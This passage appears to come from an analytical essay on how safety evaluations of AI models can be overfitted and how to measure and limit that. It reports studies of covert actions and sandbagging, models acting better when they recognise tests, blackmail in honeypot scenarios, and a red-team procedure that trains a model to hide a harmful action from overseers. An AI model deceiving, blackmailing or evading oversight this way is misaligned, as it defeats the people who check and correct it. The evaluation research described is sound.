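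Outside tests can also resemble the developer's own. The UK AI Security Institute used the automated audit tool Petri to run evaluations similar to Anthropic's on fewer scenarios. This is a useful check on Anthropic's reporting but a weaker check for overfitting, since a model fitted to one set of Petri scenarios may do well on similar ones. The two models that conducted and scored Anthropic's own audits, Mythos Preview and a variant of Opus 4.7, also came from the same family as the model under test and may share some of its blind spots.

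The Institute also found that Opus 4.8, when asked, could tell evaluations from real use with 79% accuracy, up from 68% for Opus 4.7. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, scenarios in a recognisable style will overstate its safety even on their first use.

### The claim that anti-scheming training transfers

Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI made a specific claim about transfer in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). Deliberative alignment trains a model to learn written rules and reason about them before acting. In this study, the rules concerned covert actions, such as secretly breaking an instruction or deliberately doing badly on a test.

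The researchers measured covert actions in 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, all of which differed substantially from the training data. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the smaller o4-mini.

Luck in choosing a model can't account for reductions this large. If we count each of the 180 environments as a single independent case, a failure rate of 13% has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. The best of 50 equally unsafe variants would then fail about 7% of the time. The observed rate was 0.4%, so the training must have changed how the model behaves in these environments.

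The 0.4% figure is less reliable as an estimate for new environments. Running each of the 180 environments many times makes the average precise for that set, but even a model that never failed in 180 independent cases could have a true failure rate as high as 1.7%, by the usual 95% bound. Environments within one evaluation also tend to resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The researchers call these evaluations "out of distribution" because they differ from the training data, but the team could still have used them to make decisions about training. If it compared versions of its training on some of the 26, the average mixes development scores with final ones. The finding of a fall from 13% would still hold, but a claim that one recipe reaches 0.4% and another 0.8% might not.

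The researchers were more worried that part of the improvement came from models recognising the tests. The models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers increased this awareness and more common when they reduced it, so the researchers couldn't rule out this explanation. They also found further misbehaviour when they searched for it after training. The study is good evidence that the training carried over to unfamiliar tests, but weaker evidence that it carried over to situations that don't look like tests.

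### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models, with some external safety filters relaxed. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, describe Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) describes its tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. A company can't easily tune a model on another company's internal tests, so these tests had probably not guided the models' training.

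An exchange like this could in principle measure overfitting. Let f(M, T) be the failure rate of model M on test T, and suppose that company A's test has guided the training of A's model only, and B's test the training of B's model only. The average home advantage is:

½ × {[f(B's model, A's test) − f(A's model, A's test)] + [f(A's model, B's test) − f(B's model, B's test)]}

If A's model fails 2% of A's test and 6% of B's, while B's model fails 3% of B's test and 5% of A's, the home advantage averages three percentage points. Averaging cancels out any difference in the models' overall safety, which helps the same model on both tests, and any difference in the tests' difficulty, which affects both models.

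The published results don't show a consistent advantage for models tested by their own developer. In Anthropic's tests, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were as well aligned as Anthropic's own models or better, though GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with harmful requests. In OpenAI's tests of whether a model keeps following its system prompt when a user pushes against it, Anthropic's Claude models slightly outperformed o3.

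This comparison can't rule out overfitting, because other features of the tests put each developer's own models at a disadvantage. OpenAI's staff had found the prompts for the system-prompt test by attacking particular OpenAI models, then replayed the same prompts to Claude. Prompts chosen because they defeat one model tend to make that model look worse than its rivals, so OpenAI expected Claude to do well. Anthropic had likewise designed its blackmail scenarios and similar honeypots around Claude's known problems. In both cases, tuning could have given the developer's own models an advantage that didn't show up in the comparison.

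Technical differences had the opposite effect. Anthropic ran its audits through software built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of all transcripts. Bowman and colleagues say their own set-up almost certainly caused these errors. They also had to modify the blackmail scenario for o3 and o4-mini, so the rates at which those models blackmailed (9% and 1% of runs) aren't comparable with the other models' rates.

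Automatic grading caused a similar problem for OpenAI. For its jailbreak test, OpenAI rewrote each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways. Claude scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but staff who read the transcripts concluded that most of the difference came from grading errors. The grader handled blunt refusals well but often misjudged answers that redirected the user more subtly. These errors affected every model but were more common for Claude. A developer training against this grader would have a reason to favour blunt refusals, which would raise the score without making the model safer.

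A few results are easier to interpret. For example, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 all had perfect scores on a test in which users try to extract a secret password. The Claude scores are more informative because OpenAI includes the test in its standard set and publishes its own models' results. Even so, Anthropic could have known about the published research that the test builds on.

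The exercise was also good at finding failures outside a developer's usual focus. OpenAI valued Anthropic's unusual scenarios, such as those involving whistleblowing or spiritual conversations, as confirmation that its own models generalise beyond the areas it prioritises. That seems fair for o3, but GPT-4.1 gave a simulated user detailed advice on attacking sporting events. Both GPT-4.1 and Opus 4 came to endorse some users' apparent delusions.

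None of this gives an estimate of how far either company's own scores had drifted. Anthropic's auditor started from 250 instructions, which Bowman and colleagues call fairly arbitrary, warning that the absolute scores have no meaning. The exchange also works best the first time, because a repeat with the same tests would involve models whose developers had already seen how earlier ones failed. Both companies used the results to identify weaknesses in their models, and Anthropic was preparing to release many of its test materials publicly.

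### After a model fails a release test

A developer might shelve a planned release because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authority in internal tests. The tests have then served their purpose. But as nostalgebraist noted in 2025, if the developer then tries to fix a model that failed a release test, the test starts to guide training after all.

How much this matters depends on what the developer learns from the failure. If the developer learns only that the model failed, and nobody looks at the details, the earlier result for pass-or-fail tests applies. With 300 independent cases and no failures allowed, one failed attempt raises the upper bound on the failure rate of the next model that passes only from 1.0% to 1.2%.

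A team that finds a model exceeding its authority needs to read the transcripts to learn what it did and why. Once the team writes training data in response to them, the 1.2% no longer applies. The repaired model may pass because it now respects limits in general, or because it has learned to respect them only in the scenarios that its predecessor failed. The release test has become a development test, and the team can distinguish these explanations only by testing the model on scenarios that played no part in the repair.

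The developer could instead restrict what the model can do, for example by giving it fewer permissions. If the model later passed the test, that would be evidence only about the model with those restrictions. A delay alone does not restore the test's value either.

nostalgebraist suggested a compromise, in which some tests give feedback much less often than others and, if all goes well, only once. This reduces the number of looks but can't guarantee that the last test remains unused, because that depends on the model passing it.

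### Iterating on safety evaluations as normal practice

Some alignment researchers think developers should expect to iterate on their most important evaluations. One argument on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, is that when developers first build dangerously powerful models, alignment staff will mainly try a technique, measure its effect on the evaluations used in safety arguments, and try again. Researchers today have to guess how their methods will work on future models, but staff at that point will have the real model and setting, so they can measure much more.

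The proposal includes a way to keep such measurements honest, which is to test the oversight process as well as the model. Oversight here means whatever people and tools the developer uses to judge the model's actions. Suppose the developer fears that a model writing code for its data centre could hide security flaws in the code. The procedure would be roughly as follows:

1. Choose a harmless stand-in for the feared outcome that is easy to verify, such as deleting a particular file on a server that the model has no permission to use.
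2. Have a separate team train a version of the model to cause that outcome while its code still looks good to the overseers.
3. If the team succeeds, strengthen the oversight and let the team try again.

This setup has two advantages over a fixed set of honeypots. The deleted file gives the developer a correct answer that doesn't depend on the overseers' judgment. The attacking team also trains against each new version of the oversight, so a repair that blocks only the last attack should fail in the next round.

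The developer can still overfit in the way the Claude 4 co-author described. After many rounds, the oversight may be good at stopping the attacks this team knows how to train, and at protecting this particular file. The stand-in also has to be about as hard to achieve as the real harm. If deleting the file is harder to hide than a subtle flaw in the code, the overseers could stop every attempt to delete it and still miss such a flaw.

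The argument is still a good reason not to treat all reuse as a mistake. A developer that never acted on its most realistic tests would waste its best information about how to make the model safer. But tests it has acted on can no longer serve as independent evidence for the safety case, which then needs support from evidence that the developer did not use to improve the model.

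## How can overfitting to a safety test be measured and limited?

If a model does worse on a new test than on the old test, it may have overfitted to the old test, or the new items may be harder. To find out which, the developer has to run both tests on models that nobody tuned with the old test.

### Rebuilding a safety test

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* gives a detailed account of how its team built GSM1k to match the older mathematics test GSM8k. A safety team could adapt the procedure as follows:

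1. Write new items by the original procedure. The GSM1k writers saw three problems from GSM8k and had to invent another that took the same number of steps, without help from a language model. Writers of safety items should get the original instructions, and should not know how any model did on the old items.
2. Apply the original filters. If the first team kept only prompts that made a particular model misbehave, the second team has to try its drafts on that model too. Otherwise the new set will be too easy.
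3. Check that the two sets look alike. For GSM1k, 19 people tried to pick out the one new problem in a group of five. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
4. Check the difficulty on models that predate the old test, since nobody can have tuned those with it. The GSM1k team used two models trained only on data from before 2021, and found little difference between the sets.
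5. Run both sets on many models, at the same time and with the same settings and grader.
6. Compare the change in score for models that developers tuned with the old test and for models that they didn't.

Many of the problems drafted for a new test will be discarded. The GSM1k writers produced 2,108 problems. The team dropped 689 because a second person got a different answer, 44 more after a quality audit, and another 170 to match the size of the answers in GSM8k, which left 1,205.

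Comparing the difficulty of the old and new sets is harder for a safety test. A model with no safety training may comply with almost every request in both sets, so its scores wouldn't show whether one is more difficult. The team needs older models that fail a moderate share of the items, perhaps a fifth. If these models score differently on the two sets, the team should correct for the difference rather than delete new items until the scores match. Part of any difference is luck, and matching items on noisy measurements made the new ImageNet images too hard.

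A drop in score on new prompts is very hard to interpret unless the new prompts match the old ones. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) found that one safety classifier was 91.0% accurate on published prompts and 33.8% accurate on newly written ones. But the new prompts were attacks of a different kind, so overfitting may explain much or little of the gap.

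### Separating overfitting from harder items

The sum that Recht and colleagues used for ImageNet shows why the comparison in step 6 works. For any model, the old score minus the new score is the adaptivity gap plus the distribution gap plus sampling error. A model that nobody tuned with the old test has no systematic adaptivity gap, so its change in score estimates the distribution gap alone. A tuned model's change includes both. If the distribution gap is the same for both models, subtraction removes it:

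(old − new) for the tuned model − (old − new) for untuned models = adaptivity gap + sampling error

However, the distribution gap in percentage points is usually smaller for a model that rarely fails. Suppose the untuned models fail 20% of the old items and 24% of the new ones, while the tuned model fails 1% and 3%. The gap is four points for the untuned models and two for the tuned model, so subtracting the first from the second would suggest that the tuned model hadn't overfitted.

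The bell-curve model of difficulty from the ImageNet study gives a better comparison. Under that model, a shift in difficulty that raises a 20% failure rate to 24% would raise a 1% rate to only about 1.4%. Harder items therefore explain about 0.4 points of the tuned model's 2-point increase, leaving about 1.6 points unexplained.

*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) makes this correction without assuming a bell curve. It runs a group of reference models on both tests and fits a smooth curve that predicts a model's score on the old test from its score on the new test. The inflation is the actual old-test score minus the predicted one. In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60% on the new test, which predicts 37% on the old one. It actually scores 72%, so the inflation is 35 points. *ConStat* repeats the calculation with resampled models and items to estimate the uncertainty.

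The method was tested on 61 models trained on half of a benchmark, either word for word or rephrased. The other half was used to measure the true inflation of their scores. The method detected 98% of the models whose scores didn't carry over to new items of the same kind. But these models had trained on the test, and selecting models by their scores usually has a smaller effect, which would be harder to detect.

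Dekoninck and colleagues use "contamination" for all such inflation, including inflation from choosing models by their benchmark scores, so their method doesn't identify the cause. A developer can narrow down the cause by using its own snapshots as the untuned models. A snapshot from before the first look has the same pretraining data as the released model, so any test items in that data have affected both. The developer can then search the later training data for copies of test items. If it finds none, and the gap grows across snapshots as the number of looks increases, adaptive overfitting is the most likely explanation.

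### How many items does the study need?

Suppose a model's true failure rate is 3%, but repeated tuning has brought its rate on the old test down to 1%. The team wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. The two sets contain different items, so the team can't compare scores item by item, and has to use Miller's formula for unpaired scores, which adds the squared standard errors. The number of items needed in each set is then:

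n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.97)/(0.03 − 0.01)² = 7.84 × 0.039/0.0004 ≈ 764

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With the usual correction for small counts, the number rises to about 860. Larger differences require far fewer items. Telling 1% from 20% takes only about 40 in each set, so even a small study can detect a serious problem despite a good score.

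The team can write more new items, but the size of the old test is fixed. If the old test has 300 items, the new one needs about 1,600. If the old test has fewer than about 195, its score is too noisy for the team to tell whether reuse or ordinary luck made it too low, however many new items the team writes. The team could still learn the true failure rate from the new items.

Correcting for difficulty also takes more data. In the example where harder items explain 0.4 of the two points, detecting the other 1.6 would take about 1,650 items in each set. All of these numbers are for independent items. If related items triple the standard error, as Miller found on the reading test DROP, the study needs about nine times as many items.

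### Cheaper checks

Some useful checks need no new test items. The simplest is to log each time the team looks at test results, recording which snapshot was tested, who saw the score or the transcripts, and what the team decided as a result. Without a log, nobody can reconstruct later how many candidates the winner beat. Another check is for staff to write down the reason for each training change before they see its result. Chen and colleagues required this of their search agents, which had to describe each method in a short paper that nobody could alter once the score came in.

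The team can also retest the chosen model with newly sampled answers. If they picked the model partly because its answers happened to be good the first time, the new score will tend to be worse. Retraining the model with a different random seed also removes any luck in the original training run. Both checks reuse the same prompts, so a steady score doesn't rule out overfitting to them.

A team can also measure how much selection improves its scores by making training changes that should have no effect. For example, it could train 20 variants that differ only in the order of the training data, then apply its normal selection process. If the variants fail 10% of items on average and the best fails 7%, selection alone can produce an apparent gain of three percentage points. A drop from 10% to 7% after 20 attempts at a new training method would therefore not be evidence of progress.

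*The Leaderboard Illusion* describes a small test in which researchers submitted two identical copies of one model to Chatbot Arena. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point difference was not unusual.

Twenty extra training runs are practical if each takes half an hour on one processor, as in the study by Chen and colleagues, but not if each takes weeks. This check also measures only the effect of luck. It doesn't measure how much a team overfits by reading transcripts and writing training data in response, because nobody tailors a null change to the test.

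*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) applies a similar idea to the test itself. The test should find no difference between two sets of answers from the same model. For models with known amounts of harmful training, it should find a difference that grows with the amount. Kaplan produced such models by fine-tuning on medical advice, a set share of which was subtly harmful. When the test finds no change, the tester should state how large a change it could have missed. On two small open models, this method reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points. Most of the noise came from the models rather than the AI judge, so adding questions would improve precision more than using a better judge would.

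Kaplan's results also show that a fresh test can miss a problem if it covers only one setting. One model that reasons before answering gave answers indistinguishable from those of a model trained on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same model behaved worse as the harmful share rose. If customers can switch reasoning off, the final test should cover both settings.

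### Training a model without alignment iteration

Old models and early snapshots are usually less capable or less thoroughly trained than the released model, so they are imperfect comparisons. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has proposed an experiment that would produce a better comparison model. An AI company would repeat its real training process without using anything it had learned from earlier rounds of alignment work. It would filter AI transcripts and all discussion of how AIs since 2020 behave from the training data, and keep only a simplified version of its core alignment method. Training for capabilities would stay the same.

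The resulting model would be about as capable as the released one, but its developers would not have tuned it with any safety test. It would probably behave worse than the released model, because iteration brings real improvements as well as overfitting. Comparing the two models on the old test alone couldn't separate these effects, but running both on old and new items could, since real improvement should show up on both sets and overfitting only on the old one.

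This would be by far the most expensive check. Greenblatt would ideally run it close to the scale of the largest current models, so the company would pay for roughly a second full training run and get a model it presumably shouldn't deploy. He thinks much smaller versions could be interesting too. A company could also remove iteration only from post-training, which would cost less but leave any influence from the pretraining data in place.

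### Limits on reuse and what they cost

A developer can also limit how much a test influences training. Every limit has a drawback, usually that the developer needs more test items or loses information that could have made the model safer.

The most basic way to limit overfitting is to keep the final test separate from the development test. Chen and colleagues did this by having the operating system block their agents' access to the hidden benchmark and by never mentioning it in the agents' instructions. Their final test used a different setting, which is appropriate for measuring transfer. Measuring overfitting requires final items of the same kind as the development items, such as a random half of one pool. A developer who wants to measure both needs two final tests and must learn nothing from either during training.

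Looking at the test results less often requires no extra resources, but it delays the discovery of problems and protects less than one might expect. In the earlier example with 200 prompts, choosing among 10 variants instead of 50 reduces the expected inflation only from 4.8 points to 3.3. The worst case improves faster, because the majority-vote attack gains in proportion to the square root of the number of looks, so a quarter of the looks would halve the gain.

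Another way to limit overfitting is to reveal less each time the test is used. Rounding the score on a 300-item test to the nearest five percentage points cuts the information in it from about eight bits to about four, and a pass-or-fail result contains only one. But developers then can't see small improvements, and most improvements are small. The Thresholdout and Ladder algorithms also limit what each use of the test reveals, but their guarantees require far more items than most safety tests have.

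Dwork and colleagues offer a simpler algorithm, SparseValidate, which answers any yes-or-no question about the holdout set. It reveals little about the set as long as nearly all the answers are the same. That makes it suitable for routine checks whose answer is usually no, such as whether the latest training change has pushed the failure rate above 2%.

None of these restrictions helps once somebody reads the transcripts of failed items, so they are mainly useful for a second, sealed test. The team can study its development test as closely as it likes.

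Scoring several dissimilar benchmarks together protects more against narrow training than against lucky scores. Chen and colleagues, whose searches transferred poorly when they used only one benchmark, added a benchmark only if it differed from the others in subject, data source, scoring or type of interaction. Their jailbreak set, for example, included harmful requests with an adversarial suffix, role-play requests and reworded requests. This approach requires a team to find and validate three to five tests for each kind of failure. Showing developers every separate score also gives them more to fit, as Allouah and Duchi proved. A single combined score with fixed weights reveals less, but it can hide a failure that is getting worse.

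### Replacing the items

Replacing test items regularly deals with both contamination and overfitting, but someone has to keep writing new ones. *Skywork* (2023), a report on a bilingual language model, calls this difficult and costly. It instead recommends measuring how well models predict newly published text, which researchers can collect whenever they need it. The nearest equivalent for safety would be a fresh sample of real user conversations. Developers have these conversations, but most outside testers don't, and privacy limits what either group can publish.

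Items that require expert knowledge are the most expensive. They can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars each, according to *Adaptively evaluating models with task elicitation* (Brown, Balehannina and colleagues, 2025). At $500 each, the 764 new items in the example above would cost about $380,000. Ordinary harmful requests are much cheaper to write.

A team could spread the work by replacing a quarter of the test every few months. Each time, comparing scores on the newest quarter with scores on the older ones would be a small re-collection study. But the test would change from year to year, so the team would have to run a few fixed models on every version to make the scores comparable.

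Programs that fill in a template can write almost unlimited new test items, but *A Careful Examination* points out that mathematics tests made this way cover only a tiny part of the problem space.

Brown and colleagues have a language model write the test questions instead. They show it which questions the tested model got wrong, and often that model's reasoning, and it uses these to identify a possible weakness and write a question that tests for it. A second model judges the questions and rejects 40% to 70% of them, depending on the subject, and a check for near-duplicates removes a further 20% to 50%. People also reviewed 20 questions about common misconceptions. On each one, most reviewers agreed with the judging model, although reviewers agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

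Writing questions to target one model's weaknesses is a good way to find failures, but a poor way to estimate how often they occur. The measured failure rate depends on how well the questions target those weaknesses, and different models get different questions. For a final test, the question writer should work from fixed instructions and know nothing about how the tested model behaves.

### When a model fails the final test

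If a developer repairs a model because it failed its final test, they need new data for the next test. Nakkiran and Błasiok make the same point about ordinary holdout sets.

Reserve tests postpone this problem. The developer writes several final tests in advance and seals them, perhaps with an outside body. If the model fails the first, staff can read the transcripts, repair the model and use the second test, which played no part in the repair. Dividing the items among several tests makes each one smaller, though, and the developer also has to divide the allowed 5% error among the attempts, as it would among candidates. For a team with 900 independent items, the choices and the resulting 95% upper bounds on the failure rate look like this:

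| Use of the 900 items | Attempts | Can staff read the failures and try again? | Upper bound after a clean pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One final test | 1 | No | 0.33% |
| One test that reports only pass or fail | 3 | No, they can only try again | 0.45% |
| Three reserve tests of 300 | 3 | Yes | 1.4% |
| Nine reserve tests of 100 | 9 | Yes | 5.1% |

With three attempts, letting the team read the failures triples the bound. This is often worthwhile, because a team that learns only "fail" may not know what to repair. Nine small tests allow many repairs but support only a weak claim at the end.

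Requiring zero failures also rejects many fairly safe models. A model that fails 0.5% of the time has a 22% chance of passing 300 items and a 1% chance of passing 900. A developer can instead allow a few failures, as long as it sets the number before the first attempt and calculates the bound for that number.

Reserve tests can become outdated or leak before they are used. The GSM1k team had to send its problems to other companies' models to test them, so it held back a small number of finished problems in case the rest leaked. If a model fails the last reserve test, the developer has to write more items or release the model based on evidence other than a passed final test.

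### What to ask for beside a transfer claim

A reader who sees a claim that safety training carried over to new situations can judge it much better with answers to four questions:

- How many variants did the developer train, and how many times did it look at the test? *The Leaderboard Illusion* counted 27 private variants that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena in the run-up to one release. It recommends that the site publish every variant's score and limit how many a company can test at once.
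- Who saw the transcripts, and did the same people write the training data?
- What did the developer change in response? In particular, did it add training examples that resemble the failed items?
- What was the result on fresh items, and how wide is the interval around it? The statistics are not an obstacle, since every method in *evalci* is decades old. The reader also needs to know who wrote the items and which settings the developer tested.

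For example, a developer might report that it trained 40 variants and checked the results of its honeypot test 25 times. Two staff members read the failures and rewrote part of the training data, after which the failure rate on that test fell to 0.4%. The developer then ran the finished model once on 800 new scenarios by writers who had seen none of the earlier results. The model failed 14 (1.8%, with a 95% interval from 1.0% to 2.9%). Someone deciding whether to rely on the model should use that interval rather than the 0.4%.
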